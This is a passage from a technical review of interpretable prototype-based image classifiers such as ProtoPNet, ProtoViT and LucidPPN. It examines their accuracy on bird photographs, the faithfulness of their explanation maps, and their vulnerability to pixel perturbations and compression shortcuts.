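5. It predicts the species whose anchor is nearest. The anchor has the same value, 1/√5, on each of the species' five axes and zero everywhere else.

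OPAL trains with cross-entropy alone, in a single stage of 30 passes through the data. It has no cluster cost, separation cost, projection or separate fitting of the last layer.

Similarity to the anchor is higher when a species' evidence is spread over all five of its axes. Suppose the correct species' part of the list has length r. The similarity is r if the evidence is spread evenly over the five axes, but only r/√5, or about 0.45r, if it all falls on one.

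Even so, five axes can respond to the same spot. Carretero and colleagues measured this overlap with a score that is 0% if a species' five maps peak in five different cells and 100% if they all peak in one. On CUB, the competition in step 2 reduced the score from 77.3%, which corresponds to fewer than two distinct cells on average, to 1.7%. This experiment separates two meanings of collapse that Jia and colleagues' account treats as one. Prototypes can be at right angles, and so as different as possible as vectors, while all pointing to the same patch of feathers. Different cells also don't guarantee different parts, since two neighbouring cells may both show a wing.

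Lin and Wright stay closer to ProtoPNet. They insert ten attention heads after the backbone. Each head recomputes the features of every cell as its own weighted mixture of the features of all cells, and each of a species' ten prototypes is compared with the output of one head. Two heads could still learn the same thing, so Lin and Wright add a penalty to discourage this. They score diversity from 0 to 1 by how little prototypes on the same part overlap and how evenly the prototypes cover a bird's parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 and the version with attention heads 0.277. A further penalty for matching the background raised the score to 0.427, which was more than half of the total improvement, but this penalty needs an outline of the bird in each training photograph.

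The Stiefel method and OPAL have no projection, so their prototypes are not patches of training photographs. In the Stiefel method, a prototype is a learned direction, and a search after training finds the training patch that responds to it most strongly. In OPAL, a prototype is an axis with no content of its own, illustrated by the patches that activate it. Neither method uses these patches in its computation, so Chen and colleagues' objection to attaching examples to an ordinary network also applies to them. They do, however, compute their totals from a small number of localised matches.

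### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same backbones and the same cropped CUB photographs, averaging three training runs for each. Single ProtoPNets classified 76.1% to 80.2% of the test photographs correctly, and the ordinary networks classified 74.6% to 82.3% correctly.

| Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | ProtoPNet (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
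| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

The prototype layer raised the accuracy of the two weakest ordinary networks and lowered that of the others. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong black box of the time. The combined model is still a scoring sheet, but it has 6,000 prototypes. Combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised their accuracy too.

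Cropping also made the task easier. On whole photographs, the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 versions scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, which is 4.4 to 5.8 points lower than on cropped ones. Combining the three gave 80.8%.

### How much of the later progress was tuning

Accuracy rose over the following years as researchers published new kinds of prototype network. *This Looks Better than That* examined whether the new designs were responsible. Its software, ProtoPNeXt, builds several designs from interchangeable parts. An automatic search chose settings such as the learning rate, the number of prototypes and the weights of the loss terms, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Each design got 12 days of computing on each of six backbones.

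On all six backbones, cosine similarity with the initial settings beat distance with the best settings the search found. Deformable prototypes, a newer design whose pieces can shift position to fit a bird's pose, brought little further gain. With a ResNet-50, they reached 85.5% accuracy on whole photographs, compared with 86.4% for rigid prototypes. Much of the progress that papers had credited to new architectures may therefore have come from the similarity measure and better tuning.

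The accuracy reported for the same design varies between papers. ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-161 backbone scored 80.1% in Chen and colleagues' tests, 76.1% in Lin and Wright's and 83.3% in Jia and colleagues'. These differences are as large as many of the improvements claimed for new methods.

The search could also improve the prototypes. In a second set of runs, it maximised accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, the average of three measures: how few prototypes the network uses, how consistently each one lands on the same part of a bird, and how little it reacts to noise in the image. With a ResNet-50, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. The resulting network had 253 prototypes for 200 species, so at least in this case, the network did not need ten per species.

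### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

The table shows later comparisons on CUB between prototype networks and ordinary networks with the same type of backbone. Some of the ResNet-50 backbones were pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs that suits bird classification better than ImageNet does.

| Source | Photographs | Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | Prototype network (%) |
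|---|---|---|---|---|
| *This Looks Better than That* (2024) | Whole | ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| *This Looks Better than That* (2024) | Whole | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 78.7 | 86.4 |
| Jia and colleagues (2026) | Cropped, 448 pixels | ResNet-34 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Jia and colleagues (2026) | Cropped, 448 pixels | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.1 | 88.4 |
| Carretero and colleagues (2026) | Cropped, 224 pixels | ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 80.8 |
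| Carretero and colleagues (2026) | Cropped, 224 pixels | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 85.6 |

Prototype networks from 2025 gave mixed results. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, LucidPPN scored 81.5%, below the 84.2% of an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, ProtoArgNet with a ResNet-50 scored 85.8%, slightly above the ordinary network's 85.1%.

Most of the differences in the table favour prototypes, but several of the ordinary networks were weak baselines. Carretero and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 72.6%, although the smaller ResNet-34 had reached 82.3% in 2019 on crops of the same size. They trained every network for 30 passes at the same learning rate, and their ordinary ConvNeXt-Base did worse than the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests these settings did not suit the larger networks. OPAL's 1.4-point gain with ConvNeXt-Tiny is therefore more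 informative than its 8.2-point gain with ResNet-50. Similarly, the search in *This Looks Better than That* tuned only prototype networks.

A better test of the remaining loss in accuracy is to compare prototype networks with black boxes designed to distinguish similar classes. Jia and colleagues compare their method with one such black box, PMG, which scored 89.2% with the same ResNet-50 backbone, 0.8 points more than their method. PMG led by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the three other backbones. The best prototype networks of 2026 therefore lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on cropped photographs of birds.

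There is less evidence from more varied images. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, OPAL scored 76.1% and an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny 76.7%, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) also tests prototypes at that scale. The Stiefel method's small loss of accuracy on birds also comes with a change in the explanation, because its prototypes no longer equal patches of training photographs. The network that scored 86.4% in *This Looks Better than That* kept projection.

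## Which part of the image a prototype refers to

Projection matches each prototype to one specific cell in the 7 by 7 grid of one training photograph. ProtoPNet shows the user a box around the prototype in that photograph and a box around the matching part of the new image, but not the cell itself. Whether the boxes mark what the network compared depends on how the program draws them and on which pixels influence a cell.

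### From 49 scores to a box

The program takes a prototype's map of 49 similarity scores, before max pooling, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, filling in the pixels between cell centres by blending nearby scores. It then keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest scores and crops the photograph to a box around them, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, that is 2,509 of 50,176 pixels, enough to fill a square about 50 pixels wide. A single cell corresponds to a 32-by-32 square of 1,024 pixels, so the box is already about two and a half times as large as the cell that produced the score.

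Because the cut-off is relative, a prototype that matches nothing well still gets a box. The box is a rectangle around all the pixels that pass the cut-off, so if two distant cells both score highly, it stretches across everything between them, although only the better match counts towards the prediction. ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, avoids this stretching by setting every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the map.

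In both networks, the enlargement is based on the assumption that each cell describes the part of the photograph in the same position, such as the top left cell describing the top left. Any network with the same 49 scores would therefore produce the same box, whatever its backbone.

### The pixels behind one latent patch

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect its numbers. A filter three cells wide gives each output a receptive field three pixels wide. A second such filter on top widens it to five. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid, make later filters reach further, because neighbouring cells are then further apart in the photograph. Each layer widens the receptive field according to this rule:

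new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × distance between neighbouring cells

VGG-16, one of the backbones that Chen and colleagues used, has five stages. Each consists of two or three layers of 3 by 3 filters, followed by pooling over 2 by 2 cells. Applying the rule to each layer gives these widths in pixels:

| Stage | Filter layers | Width after the filters | Width after pooling | Distance between cells after pooling |
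|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 92 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 196 | 212 | 32 |

The final cells are 32 pixels apart, which is where the figure of 32 by 32 comes from, but each has a receptive field of 212 by 212 pixels, 44 times the area. The middle cell's receptive field covers 90% of the photograph. A corner cell's extends past the edge, and the part inside covers 30% of the photograph. For ResNet-34, the same rule gives a receptive field 899 pixels wide, so every cell can depend on every pixel. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates receptive fields but never uses them.

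Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network in *Keep the Faith* to prove that the box can be entirely wrong. The input is 3 by 3 pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. Each of the network's two layers has a 3 by 3 filter with a weight of 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere, so each output copies the value diagonally above and to its left. The first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second moves it to the bottom right and shrinks the grid to 2 by 2. Enlarging this grid would highlight the bottom right of the image, although the only pixel that mattered was at the top left.

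This proves that the architecture does not guarantee a correct box. It does not show how inaccurate the boxes are in trained networks, and pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually affect a cell more than those at the edge. Xu-Darme and colleagues estimated the area that matters in practice by blackening a photograph's pixels, starting with the most influential. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPNet's similarity scores fell below a fifth of their original value before 2% of the photograph was black, an area about the size of one cell. With VGG-19, it took about 7%, or three and a half cells. However, these pixels need not lie together or inside the box. The test also measures how few pixels can destroy a match, not whether the other pixels can change it.

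### Changing the image outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the other pixels directly. They call it spatial misalignment when changes outside the highlighted region alter a prototype's similarity map. For each CUB test photograph, their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score.
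2. Draw a box round the pixels above the 90th percentile of its enlarged map. This box is larger than the usual one, which makes the test more lenient.
3. Change the pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. The program does this by gradient descent in 40 small steps, with a limit on the total change to each pixel.
4. Run the network on the altered photograph and compare the results.

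Sacha and colleagues measure how far the box moves as 100% minus the overlap of the old and new boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area). They also report the share of its score that the prototype loses, how many prototypes of other species overtake it, and the network's accuracy. The table gives averages over three training runs with a ResNet-34. TesNet compares vectors by direction instead of distance, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between species. The "aligned" versions had extra training, described below.

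| Network | Box moved (%) | Score lost (%) | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, aligned | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, aligned | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, aligned | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
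| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, aligned | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

In ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could lower the best-matching prototype's score by almost a quarter. The box itself moved less than the 24.0% figure may suggest, which for a square box 71 pixels wide corresponds to a sideways shift of about 10 pixels.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula inflates its drop in score. If the altered pixels raise a squared distance from 0.01 to 0.1, the logarithmic score falls from 4.61 to 2.40, a drop of 48%. For vectors of length 1, the same movement lowers cosine similarity from 0.995 to 0.95, a drop of less than 5%. TesNet's measure resembles the cosine, so its score would fall less even if its latent patches moved just as far. But TesNet also did better than ProtoPNet in the other columns, which depend much less on this scale. When Sacha and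 colleagues removed the loss terms specific to TesNet, its results barely changed, so they credit its similarity measure for the better results.

Their remedy has two parts. The first is an alignment loss. During training, the network processes a photograph once as usual and once with everything below the 90th percentile of a prototype's map blacked out. The loss is

λ · ‖s − s̄‖

where s is the prototype's similarity map for the full photograph, s̄ is its map for the blacked-out one, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. If the hidden pixels had no influence, the two maps would be the same and the loss would be zero. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%. The other part is masking, which covers one to six random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise.

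On birds, masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's loss of score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its ordinary accuracy to 78.6%. The alignment loss at its highest setting (λ = 10) reduced the loss of score further, to 2.9%, but accuracy on altered photographs was then 66.5%, lower than without any remedy. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, masking alone barely changed the loss of score, from 28.4% to 28.3%, but adding the alignment loss reduced it to 1.3%.

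These alterations are deliberate attacks, which ordinary photographs rarely contain. A high figure therefore shows that the surroundings can change a score, but it is little evidence of how often they do. A low figure doesn't guarantee that the surroundings have little effect, because 40 steps of gradient descent may miss the most damaging change.

The backbone also mattered. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet's prototypes lost only 7.0% of their score, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's narrower receptive field. In the blackening test, however, matches depended on a larger area with VGG-19 than with ResNet-50. Both results can hold if a match in a ResNet relies mainly on a few pixels but many small changes elsewhere can still disturb it.

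### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Another remedy leaves the network unchanged and replaces the picture that shows which part of the image matches the prototype. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces the similarity score back through the network. PRP assigns the whole score to the best-matching cell and divides it among that cell's numbers, giving more to those closest to the prototype's. It then divides each number's share among the inputs that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

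In one example, a ProtoPNet learned to recognise horses from photographs that often carried a photographer's watermark. The enlarged map for one horse prototype highlighted a corner with both grass and the watermark, whereas PRP picked out the watermark's lettering.

A second experiment shows that the enlarged maps can miss prototypes that respond to an irrelevant feature. Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The network then recognised all the test stop signs that had the square but only 6.5% of those without it. According to the enlarged maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might have picked up the square. Removing both lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%. But when they refitted the last layer, leaving the other eight prototypes unchanged, accuracy on those signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs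 stayed at 38.2%. The remaining prototypes therefore also carried information about the square. In a version with the square on half of the training signs, PRP maps showed all ten prototypes responding to it.

Wolf and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, to divide the distance between the photograph and a prototype among the pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the distance when that pixel is added to the image, over every order in which the pixels could be added. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and the distance is 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 6 with both. If A is added first, A contributes 2 and B contributes 4. If B is added first, B contributes 0 and A contributes 6. The averages are 4 for A and 2 for B, which add up to the full distance of 6.

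A photograph has too many pixels to try every order, so Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses an approximation. It treats the missing pixels as random noise and calculates the mean and spread of that noise at each layer. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity formula. Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies certain axioms, for example that a pixel with no effect gets a value of zero and that all the values add up to the result. Exact Shapley values satisfy these axioms, but ProtoPFaith satisfies them only as closely as its approximation allows.

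Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map by removing pixels, in the order of importance each map gives, from the training photograph behind each prototype, whose distance to the prototype is zero. On CUB, removing pixels by Shapley value increased the distance about 8,300 times as much as removing them by the enlarged map. The ratio was about 1,000 on photographs of dogs and 6,500 on chest X-rays. The Shapley maps spread over most of the image, including much of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that no crop can represent such a prototype, and acknowledge that their maps are harder to read.

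A similar test gives a much milder result. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, blackened up to 2% of each photograph and recorded the average share of the similarity score that survived. A lower share means that the map found pixels that mattered. They compared enlarged maps with PRP, with SmoothGrads (which averages the effect of small pixel changes over noisy copies of the image) and with random maps. These are the results for matched regions of CUB test photographs:

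| Network | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped photographs | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped photographs | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, whole photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoPNet's enlarged maps were much better than random and only slightly worse than the alternatives, perhaps because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph. ProtoTree's were barely better than random. The logarithm in the similarity score may explain part of the disagreement with Wolf and colleagues. The score falls by half between an exact match and a squared distance of 0.01, so the same map can look useful when judged by the score but almost useless when judged by the distance.

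Poor maps can also make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the highlighted regions that had less than 5% of their area on the bird. In ProtoTree, 35.4% of prototypes and 51.9% of test regions met this criterion in the enlarged maps, which made the network appear to rely on branches and sky. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, the method made little difference to the share of test regions that met the criterion, which was 8.8% in enlarged maps and 8.0% with PRP.

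PRP, SmoothGrads and Shapley values are all post hoc methods. ProtoPNet's designers wanted to avoid such methods, but its users need one to tell which pixels a prototype responds to. Rudin's objection to saliency maps also applies to the maps these methods produce.

### Prototypes with movable pieces

A rectangle also fits many bird parts badly, and a bird's pose changes from one photograph to the next. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, build each prototype from four or nine pieces, arranged in a square. Each piece is one cell in size and can move separately. For every possible position of the prototype, a learned layer looks up the image's features and calculates a sideways and a vertical shift for each piece. The similarity at grid position (a, b) is

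similarity = Σ pₘₙ · z(a + m + Δ₁, b + n + Δ₂)

where pₘₙ is the piece whose usual place is m rows and n columns from the centre, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are its shifts, and z is the latent patch at the shifted position. The network keeps the highest similarity over all positions. It scales the vectors so that a perfect match totals 1, and each of nine pieces can contribute at most 1/9. A reader can therefore see where each piece landed and how much it added.

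The shifts are usually fractions of a cell, so the network has to blend neighbouring latent patches. Ordinary averaging would shorten the vectors and needlessly lower the similarity. For example, the ordinary average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of the numbers and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and keeps the length at 1.

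This design makes the picture fit better, because separate pieces can follow a bent neck or a spread wing. It doesn't reduce the receptive field of any cell, so pixels far from a piece can still affect its match. They can also affect where the piece goes, since the layer that calculates the shifts uses the same features, and the shifts come with no explanation. The gain in accuracy is also doubtful. Donnelly and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results, but they also changed the training objective, and rigid prototypes did slightly better in the later ProtoPNeXt comparison.

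ProtoViT applies the idea to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into small squares and turn each square into a vector, called a token. They then repeatedly update every token using a weighted mixture of all the others. One extra token, the class token, summarises the whole image. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) reports that three transformer backbones with an ordinary ProtoPNet layer scored within 0.8 percentage points of the unmodified networks on CUB, but up to 2.2 points below them on dogs.

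Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, divide each ProtoViT prototype into K pieces and match them as follows:

1. Find the piece and the token with the highest cosine similarity, and pair them.
2. Remove both from the search, and consider only tokens within a set distance of the last match.
3. Repeat until every piece has a token.
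4. Add up the similarities of the pieces that the prototype has kept.

Training can switch off individual pieces of a prototype, so a simple feature can use fewer pieces than a complicated one. The network rescales the total similarity so that prototypes with fewer pieces are not at a disadvantage. If a prototype keeps three of its four pieces, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) × 4/3 = 3.2. Unlike *ProtoPFormer*, ProtoViT also keeps projection, so each piece equals a token from a training image.

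Ma and colleagues report that ProtoViT is generally more accurate than earlier prototype networks, and its rule about neighbouring tokens keeps the highlighted pieces together. But in a transformer, every token can use information from the whole image from the first layer onwards. ProtoViT also subtracts the class token from every other token before matching, so each vector it compares contains a summary of the entire photograph. Accuracy drops substantially without the class token. The score may therefore depend on pixels anywhere in the image, even though the highlighted squares mark only the positions of the best-matching tokens.

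Elhadri and colleagues still list spatial misalignment as an open problem in their survey of work up to 2025, and say it affects medical images too. The two methods from 2026, the Stiefel method and OPAL, spread a species' prototypes over different cells but do not limit which pixels influence a cell. A network could therefore spread its matches perfectly and still fail Sacha and colleagues' test.

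## What a similarity score measures

Even a perfectly placed box doesn't show what the two matching patches have in common. When ProtoPNet matches a pelican's head with a stored one, the match might depend on the white feathers, the beak's orange colour or its length. The backbone doesn't have separate numbers for colour, shape and texture. Its numbers represent whatever helped distinguish the species in training.

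Two patches can therefore be close in latent space, the space of these numbers, without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, call this a semantic gap. They argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet's comparisons only if two conditions hold:

- When the network gives two patches a high score, a person also finds them alike.
- When a person finds two patches alike, the network gives them a high score.

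Otherwise, a reader would have to interpret the latent patches, which have no stated meaning. The conditions are strict, since even two people can disagree about whether two heads look alike. A single exception breaks them, so how easily exceptions arise and whether a reader would notice them matter more than whether any exist.

### A head prototype on a bird's stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones. They started with test photographs that the network classified correctly and prototypes that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then changed the pixels around the old match and around a new target, such as the stomach. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice.

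The head prototype's best match moved to the stomach, and in one example the stomach scored higher than the head had. The network still predicted the right species. Max pooling helps explain this because it discards the location of the best match.

To see how often this worked, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 200 test photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved. They also tested a remedy called adversarial training, in which the network trains on photographs that contain harmful noise.

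| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) | Photographs where a match moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training made the matches much harder to move, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. That drop is several times the largest that Chen and colleagues reported from adding prototypes to an ordinary network.

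Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to this kind of noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising". Like the attacks in Sacha and colleagues' test, the result provides little evidence about ordinary photographs, but it shows that a patch can get a high score without looking anything like the prototype.

### Traces of file compression

Their other experiment involves no attacker. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all photographs of those species, and trained three new ProtoPNets. They then compared the scores for compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test photographs.

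For the species with compressed training photographs, the best-matching prototype's score fell sharply on the uncompressed copy, although the two copies look almost the same. Some prototypes lost much more than others, so the ranking changed too. Accuracy also fell:

| Backbone | Accuracy with the same compression as in training (%) | Accuracy without compression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
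| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the species that had compressed training photographs. If each group supplies about half of the test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had apparently learned to use compression as a sign of which group a bird's species was in.

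An ordinary network would probably learn the same shortcut. The problem is that ProtoPNet's explanations showed heads and wings, and a reader could not tell from them that compression mattered.

Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem by compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, which made the scores steadier but not completely stable. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76.3% to 77.7%, within two percentage points of ordinary training for every backbone. This remedy takes much less computation than adversarial training, but someone must first suspect that compression is affecting the scores.

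They do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and they tested only ProtoPNet. They note that people easily spot an absurd match in a picture of a bird. A misleading match could be much harder to notice in medical images, where devices leave traces in the image and doctors may hope to learn about a disease from the network.

One response is to look for prototypes that resemble the new image more closely. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures resemblance with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures that roughly follow human judgements, and reports an average improvement of 17% over *ProtoPFormer* on five datasets. It acknowledges that such measures are imperfect substitutes for asking people. Closer resemblance would not have exposed the compression shortcut, since the matched heads already looked alike.

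### Changing one characteristic at a time

Nauta and colleagues test what a match depends on by altering the photograph and measuring the change in score. They make five altered copies:

- **Hue:** they shift all the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- **Saturation:** they blend the photograph with a grey version of itself.
- **Contrast:** they blend it with its average shade of grey.
- **Texture:** they smooth away fine detail.
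- **Shape:** they bend the image along a wave.

For each copy, they compare the prototype with the patch in the same place as before:

importance = score for the original − score for the altered copy

Suppose that a patch's squared distance from a prototype is 0.02, which gives a score of 3.93 with ε at 0.0001. The five copies might give these results:

| Altered characteristic | New squared distance | New score | Importance |
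|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.050 | 3.04 | 0.88 |
| Shape | 0.030 | 3.53 | 0.39 |
| Texture | 0.022 | 3.83 | 0.09 |
| Saturation | 0.020 | 3.93 | 0.00 |
| Contrast | 0.018 | 4.03 | −0.10 |

This match depends mostly on hue and partly on shape. Reducing the contrast brings the patch slightly closer to the prototype, so contrast gets a negative importance.

Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype in general by averaging its importance values over all the training photographs. They weight each photograph by its original score, so that photographs without the relevant part have little effect on the average.

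Some results contradict what the pictures suggest. One prototype shows a red, webbed foot, but hue mattered much more than shape, and the best matches from other species showed red feet. Another shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the best matches from other species had dark and light stripes around the eye.

ProtoPNet's logarithm makes the importance values larger for close matches. In the table, raising the squared distance by 0.03 lowers the score by 0.88 points, but the same increase from a starting value of 0.31 would lower it by only 0.07. Nauta and colleagues also set the strength of the alterations so that all five move the latent patches equally far on average. If a network barely used hue, they would have to shift the colours further to reach that average. The values can therefore show that one prototype depends on hue more than another, but they are a less reliable measure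 of how much the whole network depends on hue.

Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss a cause. If either colour or texture alone is enough to sustain a match, altering just one will barely lower the score, and both will seem unimportant. The alterations can overlap too, since smoothing away texture can soften outlines. Smoothing might also remove compression traces, and their effect on the score would then be attributed to texture.

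Nauta and colleagues could not check the values directly because there is no independent record of what a prototype responds to. Instead, they compared the averages from training and test photographs and concluded that they did not differ significantly. But the p-values they report are tiny, which normally indicates a significant difference. Even if the averages did match, the values could be misleading in the same way on both sets of photographs.

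Elhadri and colleagues regard controlled alterations as faithful to the model because the results come from the model's own scores. The method gives evidence about why a patch matched. But "hue matters" is a summary of one test made after training, and it doesn't identify which hue matters or how the backbone uses it.

### Several pictures for one prototype

ProtoConcepts lets several training patches illustrate one prototype. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, replace the single point in latent space with a ball. If d² is a patch's squared distance from the centre and r sets the size of the ball, then

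similarity score = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

When r is 0.05, patches at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.04 both score 3.04, while a patch at 0.36 scores 1.33. All patches inside the ball get the same score, so any training patch inside it can serve as the prototype's picture, and projection is unnecessary.

Training penalises large balls, because their contents may have little in common. A small ball may contain no training patches, in which case the procedure removes it. In one version with 202 prototypes, 61 remained with a starting ball size of 4.0 and accuracy was 81.5%, while 188 remained with a starting size of 4.5 and accuracy was 85.2%. In tests on CUB with several backbones and three kinds of prototype network, ProtoConcepts scored from 0.9 points below the original networks to 1.2 points above them.

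Ma and colleagues give the example of a male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet's single picture suggests that the match is about the red throat, but the pictures from ProtoConcepts also share a grey head and the change to white on the breast. In their online survey, people saw explanations for a network's two most likely species and guessed which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where random guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the extra pictures help people follow a prediction, but the survey did not test whether people correctly identify the feature behind a match.

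The set of pictures accurately shows which training patches the network scores as equal, but the reader still has to work out what they have in common. More pictures can rule out features that vary between them, but cannot separate features that always occur together. If every picture shows both a red throat and a grey head, either could be the reason for the match. If the pictures all come from compressed photographs, the network could also be matching compression artifacts, and a reader who sees a set of heads may not notice.

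A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, could describe the common feature, for example as "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring". Elhadri and colleagues object that the caption would describe what the vision-language model detects in the pictures, which may differ from what the prototype network used. The caption would be another post hoc explanation that somebody would have to check.

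### A separate score for colour

The network in *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) is designed to show part of what a similarity score measures. One of its two branches processes a grey copy of the photograph. The other processes a colour copy shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and handles each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes that span several pixels.

Each branch produces a map of scores between 0 and 1 for every prototype. The network multiplies the two maps cell by cell, so a good match requires the right pattern and colour in the same place. It then keeps the highest product for each prototype and averages these over the species' prototypes. A separate network divides the training photographs into parts, so the first prototype of every species can cover the head, the second the belly, and so on.

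Suppose that a species has only those two prototypes, and that both branches have their best match in the same cell:

| Part | Grey score | Colour score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Belly | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.495 |

The reader can see that the head has the right pattern but the wrong colour. ProtoPNet would give a single score for the head.

Pach and colleagues tested the separation by shifting the hue but not the brightness of CUB test photographs. The accuracy of PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network with a single branch, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while its grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. Adding the colour branch raised accuracy by 1.4 points on birds and 1.7 on flowers but made no difference on cars, where the same car model comes in many colours.

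In a survey like the one for ProtoConcepts, 30 people using LucidPPN's explanations chose correctly 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for 30 people using PIP-Net's. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

LucidPPN explains a match better than the other methods in one respect, because its colour score is part of the calculation and no later test is needed to establish the role of colour. But the separation of colour from other features is incomplete. A grey photograph still distinguishes a white belly from a black one, which most people would call a difference in colour, and the colour branch also receives this brightness information. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that the grey branch leaves shape, texture and contrast mixed together. Compression artefacts could also affect the grey branch's scores without being shown separately.

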